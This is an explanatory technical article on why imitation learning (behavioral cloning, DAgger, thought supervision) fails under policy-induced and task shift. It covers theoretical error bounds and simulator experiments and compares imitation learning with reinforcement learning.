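# Why imitation learning fails on unfamiliar tasks, and how it compares with reinforcement learning

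## How imitation and reinforcement learning train a policy

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task by copying recorded examples of an expert at work. In reinforcement learning (RL), the main alternative, the system makes its own attempts and training favors whatever led to a high score. Engineers use both methods on robots, driving software, game-playing programs and language models, often in sequence. For example, imitation commonly serves as a warm-up before RL in research agents built on language models, according to the survey *Deep Research* (2025). The well-known weakness of imitation is that the trained system often does well on tasks like the recorded ones but badly on tasks far from them. Understanding why, and whether RL has any reason to do better, requires knowing what each method optimizes.

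### A car in its lane

Suppose a computer steers a car to keep it in its lane. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the car's position, heading and speed, the bend ahead, and the wet patch on the bend. The computer receives only an *observation* of the state, such as the image from a forward camera. Its *action* is a steering angle. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

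Most policies output probabilities, and π_θ(a | s) denotes the probability that a policy with adjustable weights θ gives to action a in state s. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats the policy's input as the full state, and the formulas below do the same. This simplification hides a problem whenever the expert could see something that the camera does not capture.

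Each steering action moves the car a little, producing a new state that calls for a new action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy, from the start of the stretch until the car reaches the end or goes off the road. A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert's attempt, with the observations and actions in order. "Expert" means only whoever or whatever produced the recording. Santana points out that human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot turns. A policy that copies them perfectly will do the same.

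### The two objectives

*Behavioral cloning* (BC) is the simplest form of imitation. It breaks the demonstrations up into one large pile of state-action pairs and trains the policy to predict the action from the state, much as one trains an image classifier to predict a label. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on putting jobs in a good order, gives the loss in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

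Here D is the set of demonstrations. Suppose the driver steered five degrees left on a bend. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.9, this state-action pair adds about 0.1 to the sum; at 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average. When the policy outputs a single steering angle instead of probabilities, the squared difference from the driver's angle usually replaces the logarithm.

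This loss does not measure how the drive turned out. A harmless mistake and one that puts the car into a barrier add the same amount to the loss if the policy gave the driver's action the same probability in both places. The loss is also averaged only over states the expert visited. A driver who keeps to the middle of the lane supplies thousands of pictures from the middle and hardly any from the edge, so the loss can be close to zero no matter how the policy steers at the edge.

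RL replaces the driver's answers with a reward, for instance one point for every tenth of a second that the car spends between the lines. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where τ is a rollout, T its length, r_t the reward at step t, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1 this is simply the expected total reward. The average runs over rollouts that *the policy itself* produces. If the car drifts to the edge of the lane in half of its early attempts, then half of those attempts carry information about the edge, and the mixture changes as the driving improves. The price is that nobody supplies the right steering angle. The policy has to come across good actions by trial, and whatever the reward leaves out (passenger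 comfort, say) training leaves out as well.

The formulas for cloning and RL are more alike than they look. Policy-gradient methods, a common way to raise J, increase the log probability of the policy's own actions, each weighted by its *advantage*, which is how much better the action was than the average action in that state. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* that fixing every advantage at 1 and drawing the state-action pairs from a stored dataset turns this method into cloning. RL therefore differs from cloning in both where the data come from and how each action is weighted. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) emphasize in *RL's Razor* that a bad attempt usually gets a negative weight, which makes that attempt less likely, and that cloning has no counterpart to this. When RL beats cloning in an experiment, either difference could be responsible.

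Some RL learns from stored logs of actions and outcomes, without fresh attempts. Training then averages over the logged states again, so, as Gao and colleagues describe, if the logs contain no successful insertion of a cup, a policy may not learn how to insert one from more logs of failure.

### The same loss in a language model

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a pretrained model further to reproduce given outputs. Zhu and colleagues treat the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action, and the language model as the policy. The SFT loss is then minus the log probability of the expert's next token, averaged over the expert's text, which is the same formula as the BC loss. Robotics engineers similarly create *vision-language-action models* (VLAs) by further training pretrained image-and-text models to output robot actions.

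The lane problem also affects language models. During SFT, the model predicts each token from a prefix that the expert wrote. In use, the prefix contains the model's own tokens, so an error in the second line of a calculation may leave the model with a prefix unlike any in the expert's text. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a model learns to operate a computer through typed commands. The state is the whole history of commands and their results, so a bad command affects both what the model has written and what it reads next.

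A language model starts SFT with what it learned in pretraining, whereas a freshly initialized steering network, as in the car example, learns only from its demonstrations. It is therefore harder to say what counts as unfamiliar to a language model, and results depend on how well the demonstrations fit the model being trained.

### Two kinds of shift

A lane-keeping policy can meet unfamiliar situations even on a familiar road. For example, a small steering error can put the car half a metre to the right of anywhere the driver drove. The camera image is then unlike those in the demonstrations, and the policy steers worse. The policy's own errors have changed the situations it meets, which is called *policy-induced shift*. The resulting growth of small mistakes is called *compounding error*, and theorists have worked out how fast it can grow with the length of the drive.

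*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an especially short feedback loop. In a human driver's record, the best predictor of braking now is braking a moment ago, so a policy that takes its previous action as an input can reach a low loss by repeating that action. When the policy drives the car, one mistaken use of the brake becomes its next input, and the car keeps braking. Held-out error on the driver's data would not have revealed this problem, because the previous action in that data was always the driver's.

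*Task shift* is a change in the test tasks, such as new rules, objects, layouts or longer missions. For example, a policy might be trained where traffic keeps right and tested where traffic keeps left. Even if it copied the expert perfectly on the training roads, it would drive on the wrong side from the start of the test. Tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks are *in-distribution*, and tasks from a different one are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

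Writers often confuse policy-induced shift with task shift, and using "covariate shift" for both encourages the confusion. Spencer and colleagues use the term for the braking loop, while *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses it for a robot that must put a red block in a bowl after the experimenters have changed the colors of the bowl and the table. Santana lists demonstrations that miss some variations of the task among the causes of "covariate shift", along with noisy sensors and imperfect experts. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that the RL literature is no more consistent. They insist on identifying which part of the interaction changed: the starting states, the observations, the dynamics, the reward, or the machinery that carries out the policy's actions. On their account,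 a mismatch that arises only because the learned policy visits different states than the data collector did is not evidence that the environment changed.

Policy-induced shift and task shift have different remedies. The classic remedy for policy-induced shift is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the policy drives, an expert labels each state it reached with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. This adds examples from the edge of the lane, but it doesn't teach the policy to keep left unless the procedure is run on roads where traffic keeps left. Task shift calls for training on more varied tasks, or for a policy that doesn't depend on whatever will change. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* takes the second approach by training the network so that a statistical detector can no longer find the drift across the training environments in its internal features.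 The resulting policy handled the new colors.

Like DAgger, RL deals with policy-induced shift by training on states the policy actually reaches. But its objective, J, doesn't cover roads outside the training set. If RL does turn out to do better under task shift, something other than the formula for J must explain why.

Success rates alone will not separate the two shifts, because a new road may cause the first mistake and drift may cause the ones that follow. *EqC* (2026), a study of robot failure detection, notes that policies frequently fail in their ordinary setup, through slipping contacts or compounding error, and that an adaptable policy may handle a scene it has never met. A cleaner check would be to score the policy's actions at states along an *expert's* path on the new road, where the policy's own errors have not accumulated, and then compare that score with its performance in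 rollouts.

### ALVINN, the early case

Both problems came up in some of the earliest work on imitation learning. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. The first version learned from 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the curvature that would bring the van back to the road's center. It then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau planned to train the network on a human driver and named two difficulties. The training images might not vary enough to cover the conditions the network would meet later (task shift), and examples of accurate driving would not show it how to get back to the center after a mistake (policy-induced shift).

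Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that the network could learn to drive in under five minutes by watching a human driver. A follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, explains how he made up for the lack of examples of recovering from mistakes. Software shifted every camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the driver's steering direction to suit each new position. The network thus learned the correct steering for positions up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line, where nobody had driven. This method works only because lane-keeping is simple enough that the right correction can be calculated, which is not the case for a robot hand that has just dropped a cup.

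The same paper gives a clear example of task shift. The network did badly on a sharp bend when the simulated training roads curved less than the test road. Adding sideways-shifted copies of gentle curves would not have helped much, and Pomerleau addressed the problem by training on the real road.

### Thoughts as a training target

A more recent proposal is to have the policy copy the demonstrator's reasoning along with the actions. A *thought*, in this setting, is a piece of text: a plan or an explanation that comes before the action. In language models the usual name for such text is *chain of thought* (CoT). *Thought supervision* adds it to what the policy must predict. Each example becomes a state s, a thought z and an action a, and the loss gains a term:

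$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,z,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)\big]$$

The car's policy would have to produce a thought, such as "the lorry ahead is drifting, leave room", and then a steering angle based on it. This is still cloning, and the loss is still averaged over the expert's states. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trains conversational agents this way before RL, with a loss that sums over every token of reasoning responses from an expert language model. If a thought runs to 200 tokens and the action to five, nearly all the terms in that sum come from the thought.

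Thought Cloning, a gridworld method, also relies on the hope that reasons carry over to new tasks better than movements do. For example, the rule "keep to the side the law requires" still works in a country that drives on the left, where a habit of steering right would fail. But at test time no expert supplies the thought. The policy generates its own and acts on it, so a wrong thought can become another early error that later steps build on.

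### Who the demonstrators are

ALVINN's first teacher was a program, and such teachers are common in current research. *Deep Research* explains that collecting expert recordings by hand is slow, costly and hard to scale. The expert in *LM-GRASP* is a search procedure, and the terminal agents mentioned above copy a stronger model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a demonstration is a reasoning strategy followed by an answer, both sampled from the language model Qwen3-32B. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fine-tunes a language model on 400,000 steps recorded from a copy of that model already trained with RL, and separately on 400,000 steps from a scripted bot.

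The choice of demonstrator can change the result. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, compared robot data from people with data from the usual scripts. Scripts tend to push actions to the limits of their range or add random noise to them. Park and Levine hypothesize that human demonstrations follow narrow paths, depend on what came before, and vary in strategy. Researchers who clone human data report several oddities that do not appear consistently in the older scripted benchmarks. Park and Levine reproduced these oddities by writing scripts with the human-like properties. With language models, the match between the model that produces the demonstrations and the model trained on them seems to matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that its Qwen3-32B demonstrations caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, and attributes this to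 the poorer match.

A demonstrator trained with RL can also make mistakes that the cloned policy learns to copy. The RL-trained model in the 2023 study succeeded in 81% of its test episodes, and its random choices put misleading steps into the recordings. The study therefore needed its second dataset, from the bot, to distinguish the limits of cloning from the demonstrator's mistakes.

The thoughts available for training depend on the demonstrator even more than the actions do. A person driving a car leaves no written reasoning, and neither does a script unless its programmer adds some. A language model routinely writes out its reasoning, which makes it a convenient source of thoughts to train on, though that text may not accurately describe how the model chose the action.

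## Proofs about how small errors grow over an episode

Theorists usually start from a cloned policy's *error rate* e, the fraction of the expert's own steps on which the policy would choose a different action. Held-out demonstrations give an estimate of e. It is harder to determine how much worse than the expert the policy will do over an episode of T steps, because its mistakes change what it observes next. Published answers for this gap range from about Te, through T²e, to a figure that grows exponentially with T, and under some conditions the gap does not depend on T. The theorems behind these answers are consistent with one another because they rest on different assumptions about the chance of repairing a mistake, the range of policies the learner can represent, and the kind of actions it takes.

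### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost of cloning can grow with the square of T. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the car is off the road and 0 when it is on the road. Let e_t be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t of the expert's drive. Then e is the average of e_t over the drive.

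When the policy and the expert both act deterministically, the argument is short. Until its first disagreement the policy has taken exactly the expert's actions, so it has met the states the expert would have met. The chance that the first disagreement falls at step t is therefore at most e_t. The demonstrations may contain no evidence about what happens afterwards, so the proof allows for the worst, which is full cost on all T − t + 1 remaining steps (counting step t). Adding up the possibilities gives

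$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e$$

The argument makes no assumptions about the road, the network or the training method. It does assume that costs are bounded and that e counts any disagreement with the expert as a full error, even a tiny difference in steering angle. The second assumption is a problem when actions are continuous.

For a worked example, take e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and let the policy err with the same probability at every step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the case in which the policy never recovers. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1−e)^(t−1) and costs every step from t onward, so the expected loss is

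$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.001 \times 0.999^{\,t-1}\,(101-t) \;\approx\; 4.9 \text{ steps}$$

Only about 9.5% of drives contain a mistake, but those drives lose 51 steps on average, which makes the expected loss 4.9 steps per drive. If the policy repairs every mistake immediately, each mistake loses only one step and the expected loss is Te = 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 steps doubles the loss with recovery to 0.2, but nearly quadruples the loss without recovery, to 18.8. The bound T²e is 10 for the 100-step drive, about twice the expected loss of 4.9, because it must also hold for a policy whose mistakes all fall on the first step.

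It is easy to construct a task in which the learner can't recover from a mistake by following the correct rule. Vodrahalli (2017), in the lecture notes *Imitation Learning*, describes a game in which the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 each round and presses one of two buttons. In the first round, the right button is the one in the picture. After that, the right button matches the picture if the previous right answer was 0 and is the opposite if it was 1. The learner isn't shown the previous right answer, so it has to rely on its own last press. After one wrong press, the correct rule therefore produces wrong answers until a second slip cancels the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a sequence-prediction task of this type. With the numbers above, it gives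 4.7 mistakes per episode.

These examples show that a policy with error rate e can do this badly, but not that cloning will produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) recommends treating T as an effective horizon, meaning the time over which one mistake can propagate. A wobble at the start of an hour's drive rarely matters at the end, so setting T to the number of steps in the full hour would make T²e far too pessimistic.

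### DAgger and the cost of one mistake

In this analysis, cloning is weak because e is measured on the expert's states, while the policy has to act in the states it reaches itself. The most direct fix is to train a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 2 learns from an expert who takes over after the first policy has acted, the policy for step 3 learns from an expert who takes over after the first two have acted, and so on. Each policy then trains on the kind of states it will meet, but a drive of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 policies.

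DAgger gets a similar effect with one policy. In the version by Ross and colleagues, the first policy comes from ordinary cloning. In each later round, the current policy keeps control of the car while the expert supplies labels, and the engineer then trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can optionally control some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor early policy may end up in states that a better one would never reach. Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting how to drive in the middle of the lane while it learns to drive near the edge.

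The guarantee depends on how much one mistake adds to the expected cost if the expert takes over at the next step. The *recoverability constant* u is an upper bound on this increase, measured against letting the expert drive immediately, over all the states the policy reaches and all the actions it could take there. For a car that has drifted half a metre, u might be a few steps' worth of cost, but it can be as large as T if the car can go through a barrier.

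To see how u enters, imagine a series of drives in which the learned policy steers for the first k steps and the expert steers for the rest. With k = 0 the expert does all the driving, and with k = T the policy does. Raising k by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the policy itself has reached. The change adds no cost unless the two would act differently there, and then it adds at most u. Summing over all T changes gives

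$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,e'$$

where e′ is the policy's error rate *in the states it visits itself*. If e′ is 0.001, and the expert can always put things right at a cost of 10 steps, the bound for a 100-step drive is 1 step. If u is 100, the bound returns to 10.

Unlike cloning, DAgger offers direct control over e′, but its theorem depends on several conditions. Ross and colleagues assume a bounded, strongly convex loss and, in the simplest version, unlimited rollouts in every round. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uTe* plus a constant. Here e* is the loss of the best single policy in the class over the combined states from all rounds. The policy that meets the bound may not be the last one, which is why DAgger ends with validation. If no policy in the class can handle both the middle of the lane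 and the edge, e* is large and the guarantee is weak.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not strictly cover most current policies. Bagnell nevertheless reports that DAgger works well outside the theorem's conditions. On a car-racing game, plain cloning went wrong three or four times per lap however much data it received, even though its error on held-out frames was close to its training error. With the same number of labelled examples, DAgger quickly reduced these failures to nearly zero. But it takes up the expert's time and attention. Spencer and colleagues call repeated querying impractical in many settings, because a person must quickly name the right control without feeling its effect.

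### When a simulator can replace the expert

Cloning often works well in practice, which a worst-case bound of T²e does not explain. Spencer and colleagues explain this by sorting imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited demonstrations in all three, so any remaining error comes from the policy class rather than a shortage of data.

In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy, so more data drives e to zero, and T²e goes to zero with it. In the *hard* regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, and the expert never visits some of the states that the learned policy will reach. A camera-only policy copying a driver who also used the mirrors might be an example. More demonstrations can't remove all of the error in this regime, and they don't show what to do in the states it leads to. Only further access to the expert can remove the quadratic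 growth.

Between them lies what they call the *Goldilocks* regime. The class still does not contain the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. More exactly, no state is more than C times as common in the policy's rollouts as in the expert's. An error rate of e on the expert's states can then be at most Ce on the policy's own states, and putting Ce in place of e′ in the previous bound gives

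$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \min(T\,C\,u\,e,\; T^2 e)$$

So cloning is linear in T here, but C can be very large. If the expert spends one step in 10,000 at the lane's edge and the policy spends one step in ten there, C is at least 1,000. For short drives, T²e is then the smaller of the two figures.

ALICE, the proposed remedy for this regime, needs a simulator but no further answers from the expert. The policy drives in the simulator to reveal which states it visits. In one version, the training loss then gives extra weight to the expert's recorded actions in those states, and the process repeats until the policy and the weights settle. The few recordings from the edge of the lane then count for more, so the method works only if the expert's data include some. Under the stated assumptions, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's falls to order Te.

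### Why asking the expert may not help

Rajaraman and colleagues reached a conclusion that appears to weaken the case for DAgger. They studied problems with a finite number of states, |S|, and allowed the policy to be any table assigning actions to states, with a separate table for each time step, so error comes entirely from having only N demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, cloning copies the expert in every state it has seen at that time step and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. The unseen states have a total probability of around |S|/N at each step, so the error rate e is about |S|/N and the quadratic bound gives an extra cost of order |S|T²/N. With 50 states, an error rate of 0.001 would take on the order of 50,000 demonstrations.

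They then proved that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case, even one that acts for N episodes and can ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. The bad case is a task where many states are rare and any wrong action leads to a dead end with no reward. Some rare states never come up in the N episodes, whether the learner watches the expert or acts and asks for advice, so it has to guess when it first reaches one after training.

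DAgger's linear bound is consistent with this result because it contains u. A dead end makes u about as large as T, so uTe also becomes quadratic in T. Querying the expert helps only with mistakes that the expert could have recovered from, because the policy can then learn how. The claim by Spencer and colleagues that the hard regime requires an interactive expert is also compatible with this result. The error they analyze comes from a policy class that is too limited, whereas the error Rajaraman and colleagues analyze comes from states missing from the data.

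Knowing the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, helps even in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, for a deterministic expert, this knowledge can reduce the learner's expected shortfall relative to the expert to order |S|T^1.5/N with no further queries. Their method splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first. In other states, it uses the dynamics to choose actions so that the learner would visit each state and take each action there about as often as the expert does in the second half. This can be computationally demanding, but the result agrees with ALICE in that a model of the dynamics can replace some of the help otherwise needed from an expert.

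### How the horizon can drop out

Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that cloning with log loss, the cross-entropy loss used in language-model training, can require a number of demonstrations that doesn't depend on the episode length T. They assume that the policy class contains the expert and is not too rich, and that the total cost of an episode has a fixed limit R.

The deterministic case shows where T goes. Let p be the probability that a policy departs from the expert *anywhere* in an episode. If p is large, the policy is unlikely to agree with the expert throughout N independent demonstrations. For a finite class containing |Π| policies, a standard counting argument then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every policy matching all N demonstrations has

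$$p \;\le\; \frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

A policy that never departs from the expert loses nothing relative to the expert, and one that does depart loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rp. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, p is at most 1.7%. This bound on p is the same for a drive of 100 steps as for one of 10,000.

Log loss matters for probabilistic policies because the log probabilities of individual actions add up to the log probability of the whole sequence of choices. Minimizing it therefore fits entire episodes, not just individual steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that the guarantee then depends on a distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories.

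The quadratic bound remains true. It fixes the per-step error e and lets T grow, whereas the horizon-free result fixes the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps. Substituting the assumptions of Rajaraman and colleagues into the new formula also recovers their T². If every step can add a loss of up to 1, R equals T, and if the policy can use a separate table for every time step, ln|Π| is proportional to T|S|. Together these give T²|S|/N, apart from a factor that depends on the number of actions. Using a single policy that applies the same rule at every step avoids one factor of T, and counting a failed episode as a loss of 1, whatever its length, avoids the other.

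Language models meet some of these conditions. They choose from a finite list of tokens, use the same weights at every position and train with log loss. The assumption that the class contains the expert is more doubtful, for instance when a human author relied on a diagram that the text leaves out. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) replaces this assumption with a condition on the expert's *value function*, the expected future reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner must be able to represent that function but need not be able to represent the expert's policy. This is a much weaker requirement in several natural settings. For example, a driver's choice between two equally good lanes may depend on tiny details, while the value of each lane changes smoothly with the traffic.

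### Continuous actions

The results above count any difference between the policy's action and the expert's as an error, which doesn't work for continuous actions such as steering angles and joint torques. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1 from n exact samples. The learner's average error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, yet the probability of matching the function exactly at a new point can remain zero. Similarly, if the expert steers 5.000 degrees and the policy steers 5.003, that counts as an error. A policy that always misses by such small amounts has an error rate of 1, and the resulting bound of T² × 1 is useless. Rounding angles to the nearest tenth of a degree makes e meaningful again, but it introduces a rounding error that can itself grow.

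How quickly can it grow? Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the growth can be exponential in T, even in systems that look forgiving. In their main theorem the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is *stable* both when the expert controls it and when nobody does, which means that the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast. The learner does not know the dynamics and gets no practice. There are tasks of this kind on which the learner can make its error ε on the expert's states small, but on which any "simple" learned policy has an extra cost of at least

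$$c\,\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon,\; 1/(ML^2)\}$$

Here c is a constant, and L and M measure how sharply the policy's average action can vary with the state. A simple policy is one that varies smoothly, depends only on the current state, and adds the same random noise (if any) in every state. For an episode of T = 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 131.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has two coordinates, x and y. For one setting of the paper's parameters, and with no control applied, the systems move as follows:

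| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.3x + 0.6y |
| System 2 | −0.95x + 0.3y | 0.6y |

Both systems settle to zero if left alone. In the demonstrations that show how the expert behaves near zero, x is always zero. The expert keeps it there in both systems by subtracting 0.3y from the next x, so these demonstrations look the same. A learner that copies this also removes the 0.3y term. In system 1, that term stopped the 1.2x term from making x grow.

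A small copying error elsewhere in the task makes x slightly different from zero. If the learner responds to x by adding ax, then x gets multiplied at each step by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. Stability requires both multipliers to lie between −1 and 1, but no value of a achieves this because they are always 2.15 apart. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the error grow by 7.5% a step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

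Since the theorem restricts the learned policy and not the training method, it also covers RL from stored data, even when the learner knows the cost function. A learner that could make a few fresh attempts would find out which system it was in. Policies outside the simple class can also avoid the bound, including those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). If the system is unstable without control, however, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows like 2^T ε, up to a ceiling, for every kind of policy trained on demonstrations alone. That theorem requires the number of state dimensions to be at least roughly proportional to the logarithm of T.

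Their positive result assumes that the expert's states at each step after the first are spread smoothly over a region, as they might be if random disturbances kept pushing the car around, and that the expert reliably corrects for those disturbances. If both policies are also smooth and the cloning error is already small, the extra cost of plain cloning is at most a multiple of T times that error, plus a term for the thinly covered edges of the region. This coverage requirement resembles the finite C of the Goldilocks regime. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted images gave ALVINN some of the same coverage without anyone having to drive badly.

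### The fixed task distribution

All these theorems compare the learner with the expert on the tasks that supplied the demonstrations, with the same distribution of starting states, the same dynamics and the same costs. The quadratic argument also applies to new roads if one measures the error rate along an expert's path on those roads, but a low error rate on the old roads does not limit the error rate on the new ones.

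The other guarantees don't cover unfamiliar tasks either. The constant C is infinite when the new task contains states that the expert never visited, and the 1.7% in the horizon-free example is a probability over episodes like those in training. The million candidate policies in that example could include one that always drives on the right and one that drives on whichever side the law requires. The two policies agree on every demonstration from a country where people drive on the right, so the theorem applies equally to both.

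Rewards earned on the same roads would not distinguish them either. One theorem that compares SFT with RL on changed tasks adds the assumption that the network is a shallow transformer.

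## Simulator experiments on why cloned policies fail

The proofs show how badly cloning can do, but not why a particular policy failed. In a simulator, a researcher can look for the cause by changing one thing, such as an extra input or the demonstrator's behavior, while holding everything else fixed and running the robot thousands of times. Most of the experiments below test policies on the same kind of task as the demonstrations, so they concern policy-induced shift.

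### A cue that accompanies the right action

Giving a cloned policy more information can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first policy can get a low loss by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light doesn't brake when it should. The policy with the masked dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives well. The first policy's error is called *causal confusion*, which means treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

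De Haan and colleagues tested this idea in a simple car-control task (MountainCar), a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. In one condition, they added the previous action to the policy's input, which in the games meant drawing it on the screen as a small number. The network and the demonstrations stayed the same. With or without the extra input, the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action generally earned less reward. In Pong, the extra input even lowered the held-out loss. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this special case, in which a policy relies on its previous action, the *copycat problem*.

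The recordings alone may not reveal which inputs are causes. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the current state, so once a statistical test takes them into account, even the true causes appear irrelevant. de Haan and colleagues therefore had to intervene. They trained one network under random masks, each of which hid some of the inputs, so that the network contained a separate policy for every possible mask. They then searched for the right mask in one of two ways:

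- **Running the policies.** They ran the policy under different masks, recorded the total reward of each episode and estimated how much each input helped or hurt.
- **Asking the expert.** They found the states where the masked policies disagreed most and asked the expert what to do there.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for tens of episodes raised the reward nearly to that of a policy without the misleading input, and the chosen mask correctly excluded that input. Asking the expert closed only part of the gap, but it took far fewer queries than DAgger. Of the two methods, only running the policies helped on the Atari games.

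The more successful repair uses rewards, so it is no longer pure imitation. It also requires each cue to have its own input variable. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar state so that every number mixed several variables, both repairs worked less well.

The experiments also included GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy on its own rollouts until they resemble the demonstrations. On Hopper, the misleading input did not significantly affect GAIL's performance, although training took about 1,500 episodes. This result is relevant to RL because RL also trains on the policy's own rollouts. On the Atari games, however, GAIL did no better than chance.

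Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. A confounder is usually a hidden common cause, but the policy in these experiments could observe every relevant variable. They attribute the failures to too little data or too limited a policy class, and argue that feedback makes the resulting errors worse.

The disagreement matters in practice because it affects whether more demonstrations should help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where they can't, because one part of a network receives as input a term that it must also output. Copying the input solves the training problem exactly, however much data there is.

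### Demonstrations built to resemble human ones

The effect of unlimited data is hard to test with human recordings, because many studies have only 50 to 300 demonstrations per task. Park and Levine built the benchmark OCBench to get around this limit. It has 28 simulated robot-arm tasks of five kinds: arranging blocks, operating drawers and windows with locks, solving a button puzzle, playing Tower of Hanoi and knocking down bowling pins. In most experiments, the policy receives exact positions instead of camera images, so poor vision can't be the cause of a failure.

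For each demonstration, a script picks random waypoints for phases such as grasping and lifting, then joins them with a smooth curve. It also varies the grip, the speed and the strategy, and it occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. A demonstrator is *Markovian* if its next action depends only on the current state. People are not Markovian, and neither are these scripts, because they follow a plan that the current state does not fully reveal.

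One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps of this data per second. In the "streaming" experiments, 25,000 new episodes replace the old ones after every 100,000 training steps, so the policy has little chance to memorize the data. Most of the results average only two training runs, and the scripts imitate human habits only roughly. Park and Levine say that robotics research should ultimately use real robots and real data.

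### Validation loss and success

On two OCBench tasks, with fixed sets of 10,000 and 30,000 demonstrations, the loss on held-out demonstrations (the validation loss) reached its minimum and then kept growing as training continued. The policies still finished with much higher success rates than they had at that minimum. Engineers commonly stop training when the validation loss stops falling, which would have produced worse policies on these tasks.

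*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports the same pattern for a simulated robot that moves chess pieces. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates and had more than doubled by the end of training. Over the same period, the success rate rose from zero to 10%, so the version with the lowest loss never succeeded. A Stanford AI Lab blog post had already warned that it is hard to tell which saved versions of a policy are good without trying each one on the robot.

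Part of the problem may be the choice of loss. Park and Levine mostly used flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into actions step by step. Its loss measures errors in those steps. The squared distance between the finished action and the demonstrator's action tracked success better than that loss did, but it leveled off after 200,000 training steps while success continued to rise.

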